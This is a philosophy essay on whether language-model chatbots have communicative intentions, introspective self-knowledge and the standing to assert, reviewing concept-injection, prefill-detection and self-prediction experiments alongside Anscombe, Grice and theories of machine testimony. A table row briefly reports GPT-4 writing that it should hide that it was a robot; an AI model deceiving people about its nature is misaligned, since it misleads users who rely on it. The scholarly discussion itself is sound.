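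In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour. When asked to give a real historical figure a new name and describe him, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life closely matches Robespierre's. GPT-4 could not have copied this use of the name from its training text, and Lederman and Mahowald find the use easier to explain if the model intended to refer to Robespierre. They conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have intentions.

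Stone and Stojnić reply with an example of a friend who plays the same game. He means to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but gets the facts wrong and describes Robespierre. They say his text is still about Robespierre, so the new name can refer to Robespierre without an intention to refer to him. This answers the claim about reference, but it does not show that such behaviour is as easy to explain without any intention, because the friend still intends to describe somebody.

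Constant Bonard's *Can AI and Humans Genuinely Communicate?* (2024) proposes a method for answering its title question. Researchers would first specify which mental capacities are sufficient for human communication, then find experiments that test for these capacities through behaviour and adapt them for AI systems. If a system's results are like people's, this is evidence that it and humans can genuinely communicate. Bonard argues that we don't need to understand the system's inner workings to draw this conclusion, just as we don't need to understand people's brains to know that they communicate. The inference from behaviour is less secure for language models, because a model's training data may describe the experiments, or the model may succeed by using superficial cues that a person would not need. A good test would therefore use new cases and, where possible, change the internal states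 that seem to explain the model's success.

Philosophers still read the evidence differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* finds no strong evidence that models have genuine intentionality or the kinds of agency people attribute to them. Williams and five colleagues, in "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", argue that some generative models may have all the kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art. The experiments support some parts of an intention to communicate much better than others:

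| What an intention to tell Ned would need | Relevant findings | How far they support it |
|---|---|---|
| A state that represents an outcome | A feature for "rabbit" is active before the line begins | Well supported for a choice of words |
| It selects words as means | Changing the features changes the line | Well supported for a choice of words |
| It persists over a reply | The feature influences the words up to the rhyme | Supported for one line of verse |
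| It leads to another attempt if blocked | Suppressing "rabbit" produces "habit" | Partly supported |
| It represents an outcome in the hearer's mind | Probes can read what a user wants; GPT-4 wrote that it should hide that it was a robot | Weakly supported |

### The network and the character

Even if researchers found a state that met every condition in the table, they would still have to decide whose intention it was. Suppose Ned asks the railway's chatbot, which calls itself Robin, for a short story in which a dishonest stationmaster tells passengers that a cancelled train is on its way. To write the story well, the network may have to represent the stationmaster's intention to deceive the passengers. But neither Robin nor the network would be trying to deceive Ned.

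Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models do something like this all the time. To predict how a text will continue, a model can infer what sort of writer probably produced it and what that writer was trying to communicate. This representation shapes the next words much as a person's communicative intentions shape what she says. Kwon's results are consistent with this account. The probe also worked on base models, which have had only pretraining, so the ability to represent a writer's intentions does not depend on a character like Robin.

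Robin's intentions need not be as fictional as the stationmaster's. When an actress says "The 9:15 is cancelled" on stage, her character tells another character something, but she tells the audience nothing about their trains. Robin, however, is addressing Ned himself, outside any story, and Ned will act on the words. If a state that represents Ned's learning about his train selects those words and corrects them when he misunderstands, it does much of what Mara's intention does, even if the network produces Robin in the same way as it produces the stationmaster.

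It is less plausible that the network as a whole has this intention. The same network can serve thousands of conversations at once. In one it may produce Robin, who tries to get passengers onto buses, and in another a salesman for a rival company who tries to keep them off. Its trained numbers are the same in both, so the intention to tell Ned about his train would have to belong to what is happening in his conversation. We could attribute it to Robin if it guided the replies throughout Ned's conversation with Robin. We could attribute an intention to the network only if the same aim guided its words whichever character it was producing.

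## Could a language model meet Anscombe's or Grice's conditions?

A state inside the network might guide Robin's replies to Ned much as Mara's intention guides hers. Anscombe would also require that Robin know what it is saying without observing itself, and Grice would require that it have evidence, including evidence about its own will, that it will do what it says. Anscombe's condition looks hard for a chatbot to meet. The network receives its own earlier words as input, so it may seem that Robin can find out what it has said only by reading it.

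### A draw between three words

Suppose Robin's reply so far is "The 9:15 is". The network assigns a probability of 60% to "cancelled", 30% to "delayed" and 10% to "on time" (treating "on time" as one token). The sampler, a separate piece of software, then picks one at random according to these probabilities. This time it picks "cancelled".

Before the draw, someone who could read the network's numbers would know that Robin is about to say something about the state of the train, and that the word will probably be "cancelled". She could not know that Robin is about to tell Ned his train is cancelled, because the word has not been drawn yet. If Robin announced beforehand that it would say "cancelled", it would be wrong four times in ten. The draw happens outside the network, which then receives the word as input, much as Ned receives it on his screen. Judged by this step alone, Robin is like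 a speaker who has to listen to herself to find out what she is saying.

If the sampler always took the most probable word, "cancelled" would be certain. But Mara's words may be just as certain when she talks in her sleep, and she doesn't know what she is saying then. If we counted the sampler as part of Robin, the choice would happen inside Robin, but the network would still have to read the result.

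Most steps leave less to chance than this one. Entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token is certain. For Robin's three words it is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of a chat model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, at each token and found a median of 0.02 on its own replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. An entropy of 0.02 is roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99.7% and 0.3%, so the draw usually has little effect on which token the model produces. The steps that matter to Ned are the exceptions, where different words would tell him different things.

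### A plan that settles the content

Now suppose that, before the sentence begins, the network is in a state that will lead the reply to convey that the train isn't running. It might then give "cancelled" a probability of 60%, "withdrawn" 30% and "off" 10%. The sampler still selects the word, but Ned learns the same thing whichever word it selects. So there is now a fact about what Robin is going to tell him, which someone could know without knowing how Robin will put it, and the same is often true of Mara.

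A plan can also compensate for sampling errors. Suppose a reply has 20 points, and at each one the sampler has a 1% chance of picking a word that changes what Ned learns. If nothing corrects these errors, the reply has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of conveying the planned message. If the plan persists and later words correct nine in ten errors, as in "delayed, or rather cancelled", the chance rises to about 98% (0.999²⁰). Anscombe's speaker needs to reliably say what she sets out to say, and a plan could make this possible even with a random sampler.

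The rhyme study found that a network can choose a word several words ahead. G. and Lindsey found something similar for topics. They gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open-ended requests, such as naming a food and explaining why it is interesting, and collected 50 replies to each. For every request, the chat model's replies covered fewer topics than replies from the same model with only pretraining. They then forced the chat model to begin its reply with a few words on another topic, such as "Haggis is". This raised the entropy of the text that followed in all eight cases, which suggests the inserted words conflicted with a topic the network had already chosen.

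So there can be something for Robin to know about its reply before the words appear. That doesn't show that Robin knows it, because the course of Mara's digestion is also settled in advance, and she need not know what it is.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can distinguish words they chose from words that someone else put into their replies. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply (a prefill). When Lindsey then asked whether the model meant to say that or if it was an accident, Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that it was an accident.

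The model could arrive at this answer in two ways. It might reread the conversation and work out that "bread" is an odd reply to that sentence. Or it might use a state from just before the word appeared, when the network had already computed what it was likely to say. Later steps can draw on such states as well as on the text.

To distinguish between these explanations, Lindsey changed the earlier states without changing the text. He recorded the network's activity when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing bread. He then added this pattern to the network's activity while it processed the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The model's later output tended to describe "bread" as the intended word and to give an invented explanation of why bread had come to mind.

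Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and used several controls:

- Adding the pattern for some unrelated word tested whether any disturbance would do. The drop in disavowals was larger with the matching word.
- Adding the matching pattern after the prefill, during the question about whether it was an accident, had no similar effect.
- The model had to copy out the original sentence, which checked that the added pattern had not simply overwritten what it read.

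The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other models showed it to some degree. It was most pronounced when Lindsey added the pattern slightly more than halfway through the network's layers.

The result is good evidence that the model's answer depends on its earlier states, but it is less clear that those states are intentions. Lindsey suggests that the network may check how likely the inserted word was, given its own earlier predictions, and he treats these predictions as "intentions" because the sampler draws the model's words from them. But a network also makes predictions while it reads Ned's question, and nobody would say that it intends Ned to type "train". A prediction might count as an intention if the network's own output follows from it. In this experiment, the researcher supplied the word, so no output followed from the prediction.

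### Detecting an injected thought

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best choice of layer and strength. To succeed, it had to identify the injected concept, and it had to say that it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

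To check whether the added patterns just make a model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The patterns did not increase the number of yes answers. Random patterns sometimes led the model to report an injected thought, but they had to be much stronger, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. When the prompt did not mention injections and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

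Two further experiments tested how well models separate their thoughts from the text they are reading or writing. In the first, Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked in separate trials what word it was thinking about and what the sentence was. All the models answered both questions correctly at rates well above chance. In the second, he told models either to think about aquariums or not to while they copied out a sentence about something else. The models' internal pattern for aquariums was stronger when they were told to think about aquariums, but it usually stayed above its normal level even when they were told not to.

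Lindsey calls the abilities he found "highly unreliable" and does not claim that one general mechanism explains them. Injecting a concept at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, had no effect in the prefill experiment. He requires a model's report of an internal state to be accurate, to depend on the state, to do so by an internal route, and to come from a representation that the model is in that state. He offers only indirect evidence that models meet the last requirement.

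### Replications and criticisms in 2026

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open-weight models. Among coherent replies, detection peaked at 53.9% in Qwen3-235B and 31.7% in Llama 3.1 405B, with no false alarms. The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept, which neither did more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then largely make up what it is.

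The controls give further reason for caution. After an injection at some layers, Qwen said that another model had been injected about as often as it said that it had been injected itself. At a layer where the two rates differed, Qwen still sometimes reported feeling as though it had hands (29% of the time at one setting), though it reported an injected thought more often.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Some features respond to the disturbance the concept causes and suppress others that would produce the answer "No". Naming the concept depends on largely different features in later layers. Before any further training, the model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, which has published versions from each stage of training, the ability to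 tell the difference first appeared in preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected a concept that researchers had injected only in an earlier turn.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that any of this amounts to introspection. Lindsey's trials were either normal or disturbed, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the network unaltered but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the prompt offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference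 apart. Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on an internal state, but the program would not represent that state as its own.

These criticisms apply mainly to the detection of injected thoughts. They apply somewhat less to the prefill result, because a general sense that something is odd would not explain why the model accepts the word only when a matching concept is added before the reply. G. and Lindsey found a similar result in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to answer a question and then report whether someone had supplied the beginning of its answer. After the answer was complete, they replaced the states stored while the network read the question with states from a different question. For example, if the model had freely chosen a food but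 the new states came from a question about haggis, it could wrongly report a prefill. They produced this error for all eight requests. In the opposite test, where the answer had been prefilled, the model correctly reported this with a probability between 56% and 99%. Substituting states that matched the inserted topic lowered the probability to below 1% in four cases out of five, and to 16% in the other.

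Newer models can also detect some inserted replies without injected concepts. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of inserted replies that contradicted its usual preferences, depending on the insertion method, and never disowned its own replies. It often returned to its usual preference without flagging anything wrong with the earlier text.

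### Practical knowledge or inner observation?

When Opus 4.1 disowns "bread", it treats the word as the mistake and keeps its account of what it meant, as Anscombe's shopper does when he finds margarine in his basket. This is the best reason to treat the prefill experiment as evidence of practical knowledge. But the shopper finds the margarine by looking, and Anscombe never denied that people discover their slips by observation. Her claim is about the ordinary case, in which nothing has gone wrong and the speaker knows what she is saying without observation. The prefill experiment does not test this case, because the word in question is always one that the model did not choose.

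The model's answer also seems to be about whether the word matches its earlier state, rather than whether it produced the word. Suppose Mara is about to say "It's cancelled" when her colleague, who has a similar voice, says it first. Mara knows that she hasn't spoken, even though the words match what she was going to say. A language model may be unable to distinguish words it produced from words that merely match its earlier state. The network's states depend on the text it receives, so a fresh copy given the complete transcript would compute the same states as the copy that wrote it. The fresh copy would then have as much reason to call the words its own. This is an inference from how these networks operate, and none of the experiments tested it.

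Even a perfect detector of internal states would not clearly meet Anscombe's condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, philosophers have traditionally pictured introspection as an inward gaze at a mental state, and the literature still uses the term most often for inner observation. Anscombe would presumably say that a speaker who looked inward to discover what she was saying was still observing herself. G. and Lindsey's result fits this picture well. They could change the model's verdict even after it had finished its answer, which suggests that the network compares the stored topic with the text only when a question requires it. Mara may also think about what she is saying only when someone asks, but on Anscombe's account she does not answer by comparing a record of her intention with a record of her words.

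For a model's report about its own reply to express practical knowledge, the state behind the report should also help to produce the reply. Researchers have shown these two effects only separately. Changing the feature for "rabbit" changed the line of verse, and changing the stored topic changed what Llama said about its own answer. None of them has shown one state having both effects in the same reply. If someone did, the report would no longer look like a bystander's. On Campbell's account of practical knowledge, we would not also need to find a separate belief about the reply.

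Some readers of Anscombe would set a weaker condition. *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* draws on Aquinas to argue that practical knowledge is thought that aims at producing something within the agent's power. It denies that an agent must always know without observation what she is intentionally doing. On this reading, if Robin's representation of what it is telling Ned helps to bring the telling about, it would not matter that Robin has to read its earlier words, much as a painter has to keep looking at the wall.

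Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, denies that even this is possible. He is willing to attribute knowledge to chatbots but argues that they do not base what they say on it, and that more data and training will not change this, because of how developers train the underlying models. The experiments count against the strongest form of this claim, since changing what a network represents can change what it writes. Broersen could reply that representing a word or a topic is much less than having knowledge. To answer him, researchers would have to change the network's representation that the 9:15 is cancelled and see whether everything that depends on it changes too, including any advice about the bus.

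Anscombe also asks whether the speaker accepts the question "Why?" After the injection, Opus 4.1 accepted the question about "bread" and gave a reason, although it had not chosen the word. So an answer is weak evidence of intention unless we know where it comes from. People also invent reasons for their behaviour, as psychologists have known since the 1970s, but we usually have independent grounds for thinking that a person was acting.

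### What a model can predict about itself

Grice would let Robin use evidence, including its own words. Suppose Robin writes, "I'm going to list the trains to Alder." To intend this in Grice's strict sense, Robin would have to infer from its will, abilities and circumstances that it will list them. Researchers have mostly studied whether models can predict what they would do and whether they know what they can do.

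The best-known early study is *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which they took to show that it had access to facts about itself that the second lacked. Song and colleagues later argued that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. They found no advantage beyond what this similarity would explain. As Singh and colleagues note, Binder's model might also have succeeded by running through what it would do.

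For Grice's purposes, running through a reply would still be a way of getting evidence. But while Mara can imagine what she would say to a rude passenger without deciding to say it, a language model may predict its reply using the same steps it uses to produce one, so that predicting a reply and settling on it are hardly distinct. If so, its predictions might be closer to the beliefs that Marušić and Schwenkler identify with intentions than to anything Grice's agent infers. This too is an inference, and the studies of self-prediction do not address it.

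In 2025 researchers tested whether models can report tendencies they picked up in training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices that were never described as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for the options' features. The models could report these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports. Plunkett and colleagues allow that the models might be recalling stored facts about themselves. That would be enough for Grice, since Mara also relies on what she remembers of her record.

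Work by Singh and colleagues from 2026 suggests that some of a language model's apparent self-knowledge comes from the question. In one task, Llama 3 70B had to predict whether its own stored facts or conflicting text in the prompt had more influence inside the network. Choosing from three possible answers, it was right 46% of the time for one measure of influence and 54% for the other. A simple classifier trained on only the names in the question, such as "France" and "Rome", was right about 50% and 55% of the time. The model could therefore have done as well without consulting its own states.

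Forecasts of success are closer to Grice's premise about ability. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. According to Lindsey's summary, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities to the answers to multiple-choice questions, if the format was right, and that further training could teach a model to predict whether it knew an answer. However, a chatbot that gets 60% of its answers right can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a 60% chance of being right, and those forecasts would not help Ned decide which answers to trust.

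Models can also judge whether they can do something without using the ability in question. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mechanism for deciding whether the model knows about someone seems to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. Grice could accept a judgment made this way, just as he could accept Mara's relying on her record without checking that her voice works. But these results are mostly about answering questions, so we can learn little from them about whether Robin can predict that it will complete a task with many steps, where a failed search or an impatient passenger might stop it.

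The inference from the will is the hardest part of Grice's account to find in a model. If 45 of Robin's 50 replies to some request are about pizza, Robin could be 90% confident that its next reply will be about pizza, but so could anyone else who had seen the record. Grice's agent is supposed to have evidence about this particular occasion, namely that her will is now set on something. G. and Lindsey's stored topic is the nearest thing to this in the experiments, since the model's verdict about its answer depends on that topic. But the model used the topic to judge an answer it had already given, and a prediction would have to come before the answer.

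### Why "I will" settles neither test

Chatbots write "I'll check the timetable" because people write such sentences and because developers train chatbots to write as helpful assistants do. Writing the sentence can help make it true, because once it is in the text, the network is more likely to continue with something that looks like checking a timetable. This resembles the self-fulfilling expectations in Velleman's theory, but it does not require Robin to expect anything. The sentence would probably have much the same effect if a railway engineer inserted it as a prefill.

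Suppose the railway looks for evidence by running two tests of 100 conversations each. In the first, Robin can look up the timetable. It writes "I'll check" 95 times and checks 92 times. In the second, the engineers disconnect the timetable and say so in the text Robin receives. If Robin still writes "I'll check" 95 times, its use of the sentence does not depend on evidence about what it can do, and Grice would have no reason to treat the sentence as expressing a belief based on such evidence. If Robin writes it only 3 times, its use of the sentence does depend on that evidence. But Robin might have learned this in training as a rule about what to write when a connection is missing, so the engineers would still have to find out whether it draws on anything like its own will.

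Anscombe's test would also remain open, since neither result shows how Robin would support the sentence or what it would correct if it failed to check. It is unclear, too, whether an intention could last between Ned's messages, when the network may be doing nothing with his conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, some philosophers hold that a person who intends to do something later is already in progress towards doing it, even if she is only biding her time. Perhaps the saved text can play the part that memory plays when Mara is asleep and still intends to go to work in the morning.

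In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues provide evidence about how well models grasp what a statement requires of the person making it. They use Moore's paradox, the absurdity of asserting sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could well be true. They tested 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without written reasoning. They wrote sentences of this form about 200 facts and compared them with ordinary sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" and with contradictions such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

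Overall, the models judged the paradoxical sentences to make less sense than the ordinary ones and more sense than the contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. The models' judgments also depended on what the speaker was doing. When a pupil only read out "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added that she didn't believe it, the models' acceptance of the combination rose by 53 percentage points with written reasoning and 40 without. The same setting raised their acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

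Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They asked each model what a speaker would be likely to say in 12 situations, which differed in what was true, what evidence she had and what she believed. Most of the models answered that she would say only what she believed, even when her evidence was against it. Separately, they asked which situations a speaker might be in if she said the paradoxical sentence. If a model were reasoning about speakers, its answers to the two questions should match, but usually they did not. When they wrote out their reasoning, models in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations in which, according to their answers to the first question, the speaker would not have said the sentence. In that reasoning, they often recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it. Zheng and colleagues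 conclude that the models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers."

The models judged an imaginary speaker, so the study does not show what produces their own assertions. It also did not include statements of intention, such as "I'm going to check the timetable, but I don't believe I will." But it does show how a model could avoid that sentence in its own replies without having a belief about what it will do. The model would only need to have learned that people find the sentence odd.

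### What would decide each condition

The tests in the table's last column are inferences from Anscombe's and Grice's accounts. None of the papers proposes them in this form.

| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against | Result that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe: the speaker knows what she is saying without reading it back | Lindsey's prefill result; G. and Lindsey's stored topics | Both involve comparing a state with the text | A model reports what it is about to convey before any word of it appears, and changing the plan changes the report and the reply together |
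| Anscombe: her understanding helps to make the utterance what it is | Changing "rabbit" changes the line | The evidence covers words and topics, not telling somebody something | Changing only whether the model is answering Ned or writing a story changes both its words and its account of what it is doing |
| Anscombe: she corrects her words, not her account of what she meant | Opus 4.1 disowns "bread"; Opus 4.5 often goes back to its usual preference | An injected concept leads Opus 4.1 to accept a word it did not choose | After a bad draw by the sampler, with no prefill, the model restores the content it had planned |
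| Anscombe: she accepts the question "Why?" | Models readily give reasons | Opus 4.1 invents a reason for an inserted word | The reason a model gives is one that, when researchers remove it, changes what the model does |
| Grice: she has evidence about her abilities and circumstances | Calibrated answers; accurate reports of trained tendencies | Most of the evidence concerns single answers or choices | Forecasts of long tasks that stay accurate when researchers change the tools and obstacles |
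| Grice: she infers what she will do from her will | The stored topic affects Llama's verdict about its own answer | The verdict comes after the answer; self-prediction may need no inference | Changing the stored plan changes the forecast, and evidence of an obstacle lowers the forecast while the plan stays the same |
| Grice: she believes that she will act | Models write "I will" and often follow it up | Training could produce the sentence without the belief | The forecast guides other choices, such as whether to tell Ned to wait, even when the model never writes "I will" |

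## Whether machine output can be testimony without an intention

Suppose Robin fails all of these tests. No state in the network represents what Ned will come to think, and Robin has no beliefs about what it will do and doesn't know what it is saying without reading it back. Robin still writes that the 9:15 is cancelled, and Ned still goes to find a bus. Coady's and Graham's definitions and the assurance view would not count the message as testimony. Even Lackey's hearer testimony would exclude it, if it requires someone who means to express something. But unlike Mara's mumbling in her sleep, the message depends on what the control room has reported. Several philosophers have therefore looked for something other than an intention that could make a machine's statement an assertion, or something close to one.

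### Something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to assert, neither of which includes an intention. The speaker must produce outputs with descriptive functions, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to describe how things are. Models that have had only pretraining fail this requirement, since their outputs are supposed only to be likely continuations of a text. Developers can train a model further to give correct answers, or answers that its sources support. Butlin and Viebahn think that a model trained in this way may meet the first requirement but will still fail the second. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that a sanction, as Butlin and Viebahn understand it, has three conditions:

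- the people who deal with a speaker keep track of its credibility;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Passengers can learn that Robin is unreliable at weekends. Some chatbots may meet the second condition too, because raters' judgements of their credibility shape their replies during training. But Butlin and Viebahn do not think losing credibility is bad for any current chatbot. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, yet it is implausible that it asserts anything. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it.

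Dora might seem to be a counterexample, since she still asserts that the signal was red when she has hardly any credibility left to lose. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that she is the kind of speaker who suffers from losing credibility, and that she already has. The third condition's benefit to hearers is less clear. The prospect of disbelief gives Mara a reason to check her screen before she speaks, but her passengers would benefit from the check whatever her reason for it. If complaints reliably led engineers to correct Robin's mistakes, Ned would benefit in the same way. The condition therefore helps much less to explain why it makes sense to believe Mara than why it makes sense to reproach her.

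### Objectives

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, stay closer to Grice. They adopt Armstrong's 1971 suggestion to replace the speaker's intention with an objective. A person can have an objective with little confidence of achieving it, so Dora can have the objective of convincing the jury. Like Núñez's "practical commitment", an objective can take the place of an intention in such cases without raising the question of the belief condition. Green and Michel also think that some intentions, especially those formed before any action, are closely connected with consciousness, whereas objectives need not be.

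An objective is still more than a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner has a goal because it adjusts its behaviour until it reaches a certain result. Green and Michel attribute an objective to a machine only if it contains a representation such as "Put the marble in the bowl" and treats this as a change to make in the world. The machine must also be able, for example, to tell marbles from dice and infer that a marble in the bowl is not in the cup.

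Green and Michel illustrate the difference with two traffic systems. Traffic I, a computer linked to roadside cameras, writes to tell a driver that she was travelling at 100 km/h where the limit is 80 and must pay 50 euros. The letter conveys information, but they doubt that Traffic I asserts anything. RobotCop patrols the hard shoulder, asks drivers why they were speeding and decides whether to give them a warning or a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel argue that attributing beliefs and objectives to RobotCop best explains its behaviour, and that it does assert things, on behalf of the police.

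RobotCop does not need the further aim Grice requires, that the driver recognise what it is trying to do. Green and Michel support this with the example of a letter in which a Missouri tax official tells a taxpayer that she owes 198 dollars. The official may also lack this aim, but he still tells her that she owes the money, because the state has authorised him to write and he stays within what the state is committed to.

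Green and Michel wrote in 2022 about machines that engineers could build, but they knew of none that existed. Robin may be closer to RobotCop than to Traffic I, since it can ask Ned which train he means and adapt its answer. But to have the objective of informing Ned, it would still need a state that represents Ned being informed. The rhyme study found a state that represents the end of a line of verse, a much simpler outcome. So replacing intentions with objectives removes the difficulty about confidence but leaves most of the difficulty about representation.

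### Speaking for the railway

Green and Michel take the idea of a machine that speaks for others from Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013). In Nickel's example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy a bag of wholewheat flour. He doesn't remember the brands or know the price, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa does the talking in the shop, but if anyone asks why she bought that flour, Bart has to answer.

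Nickel divides the authorship of a machine's statements in the same way. The machine supplies the content. When Google Maps gives directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, for example, no engineer has composed them, and perhaps no human being has ever thought of that route. The machine's statements can even be insincere in a sense, for example if a coffee retailer paid engineers to make a navigation system send drivers past its shops while claiming to give the fastest route. But Nickel thinks responsibility for the statements belongs to a person or company, or to nobody. On this view, it would be absurd to hold the machine accountable, because it cannot vouch for its own reliability.

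Companies may prefer the last of these. Nickel imagines an airline whose automated system sells tickets at the old price on the day of a price rise. The airline argues that the sales do not bind it because they do not reflect its intentions. Nickel expects laws and institutions to partly settle whom such a system speaks for.

Williams and Bayne object that many chatbots have no obvious principal, meaning someone on whose behalf they speak. If Ned asked a general-purpose chatbot about the causes of the First World War, it would be hard to name anyone who had endorsed its answer in advance. The objection is weaker in Robin's case because the railway put Robin on its website to answer passengers' questions.

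Butlin and Viebahn have an objection that applies even to Robin. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on an assertion made by whoever is behind the script. A spokesman with more freedom makes his own assertions about what his principal thinks, and others can sanction him if he gets this wrong. Robin fits neither description. Nobody at the railway wrote its sentence, and to be like the spokesman, Robin would need the capacities that the appeal to proxies was supposed to make unnecessary.

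A defender can answer that the railway may be committed to the sentence without having asserted it. Green and Michel describe a state that taxes everybody at 6%. If someone earns 50,000 dollars, the state is committed to demanding 3,000 dollars from her, even if it hasn't demanded anything yet. Similarly, the railway can commit itself to whatever Robin tells passengers about its trains. Ned then has somebody who must answer for the message, but still no person who meant to tell him about the 9:15. The railway may also have little to answer for if it prints "Replies may contain errors" under every answer.

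### AI-testimony and make-believe

Freiman agrees that machines lack intentions and that people must bear the responsibility for what machines produce, but he thinks that beliefs acquired from chatbots need a category of their own. He calls it AI-testimony and sets three conditions:

- the output states a proposition, or lets the hearer infer one;
- an AI generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;
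- receiving it is similar, as an experience, to receiving testimony from a human.

Robin's message qualifies, but the loudspeaker's announcement does not, because Mara recorded the words. A text from Ned's brother that Ned's phone reads aloud does not qualify either. The third condition can be met to different degrees, so a humanoid robot that spoke to Ned face to face would meet it more fully than Robin does.

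On Freiman's full definition, a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the proposition is true. This is too generous. If Robin lost its connection to the control room and correctly guessed that the 9:15 was cancelled, Ned would satisfy the definition without knowing that the train was cancelled. The definition needs a further condition about reliability. The similarity condition, however, seems to contribute nothing to knowledge. Ned's belief is no better supported if Robin's words appear gradually, as though someone were typing them, and Freiman mentions the complaint that such features can be manipulative.

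Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mallory (2023) accepts in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless. Rather than propose a new kind of testimony, he argues that people treat the outputs as props in a game of make-believe. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger on stage, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. We can learn about the real world from some such games. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine Italy as a boot so that we can find a real town. Ned likewise learns about a real train by making believe that someone called Robin is telling him about it.

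Mallory's main case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum developed in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He thought the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had really believed she had met a new kind of person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

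This is a plausible account of the secretary, but pretence alone cannot explain how Ned learns anything. As Mallory recognises, people can also pretend that a Ouija board is answering their questions. He compares chatbots with pocket calculators, whose results we can trust because they correspond systematically to the right answers. Ned then uses the pretence to interpret the message, and he may believe it because Robin is reliable.

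Williams and Bayne complain that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. On his view, better models only make more convincing characters. Williams and Bayne think chatbots have come closer to being speakers in substance as well as in appearance.

### Half-way to asserting

When somebody asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, and she has little idea of what other people know. But she can learn from a carer who tells her that the animal in the picture is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne call speakers like her proto-asserters, because they have only some of the features of an asserter, or have them to a limited degree.

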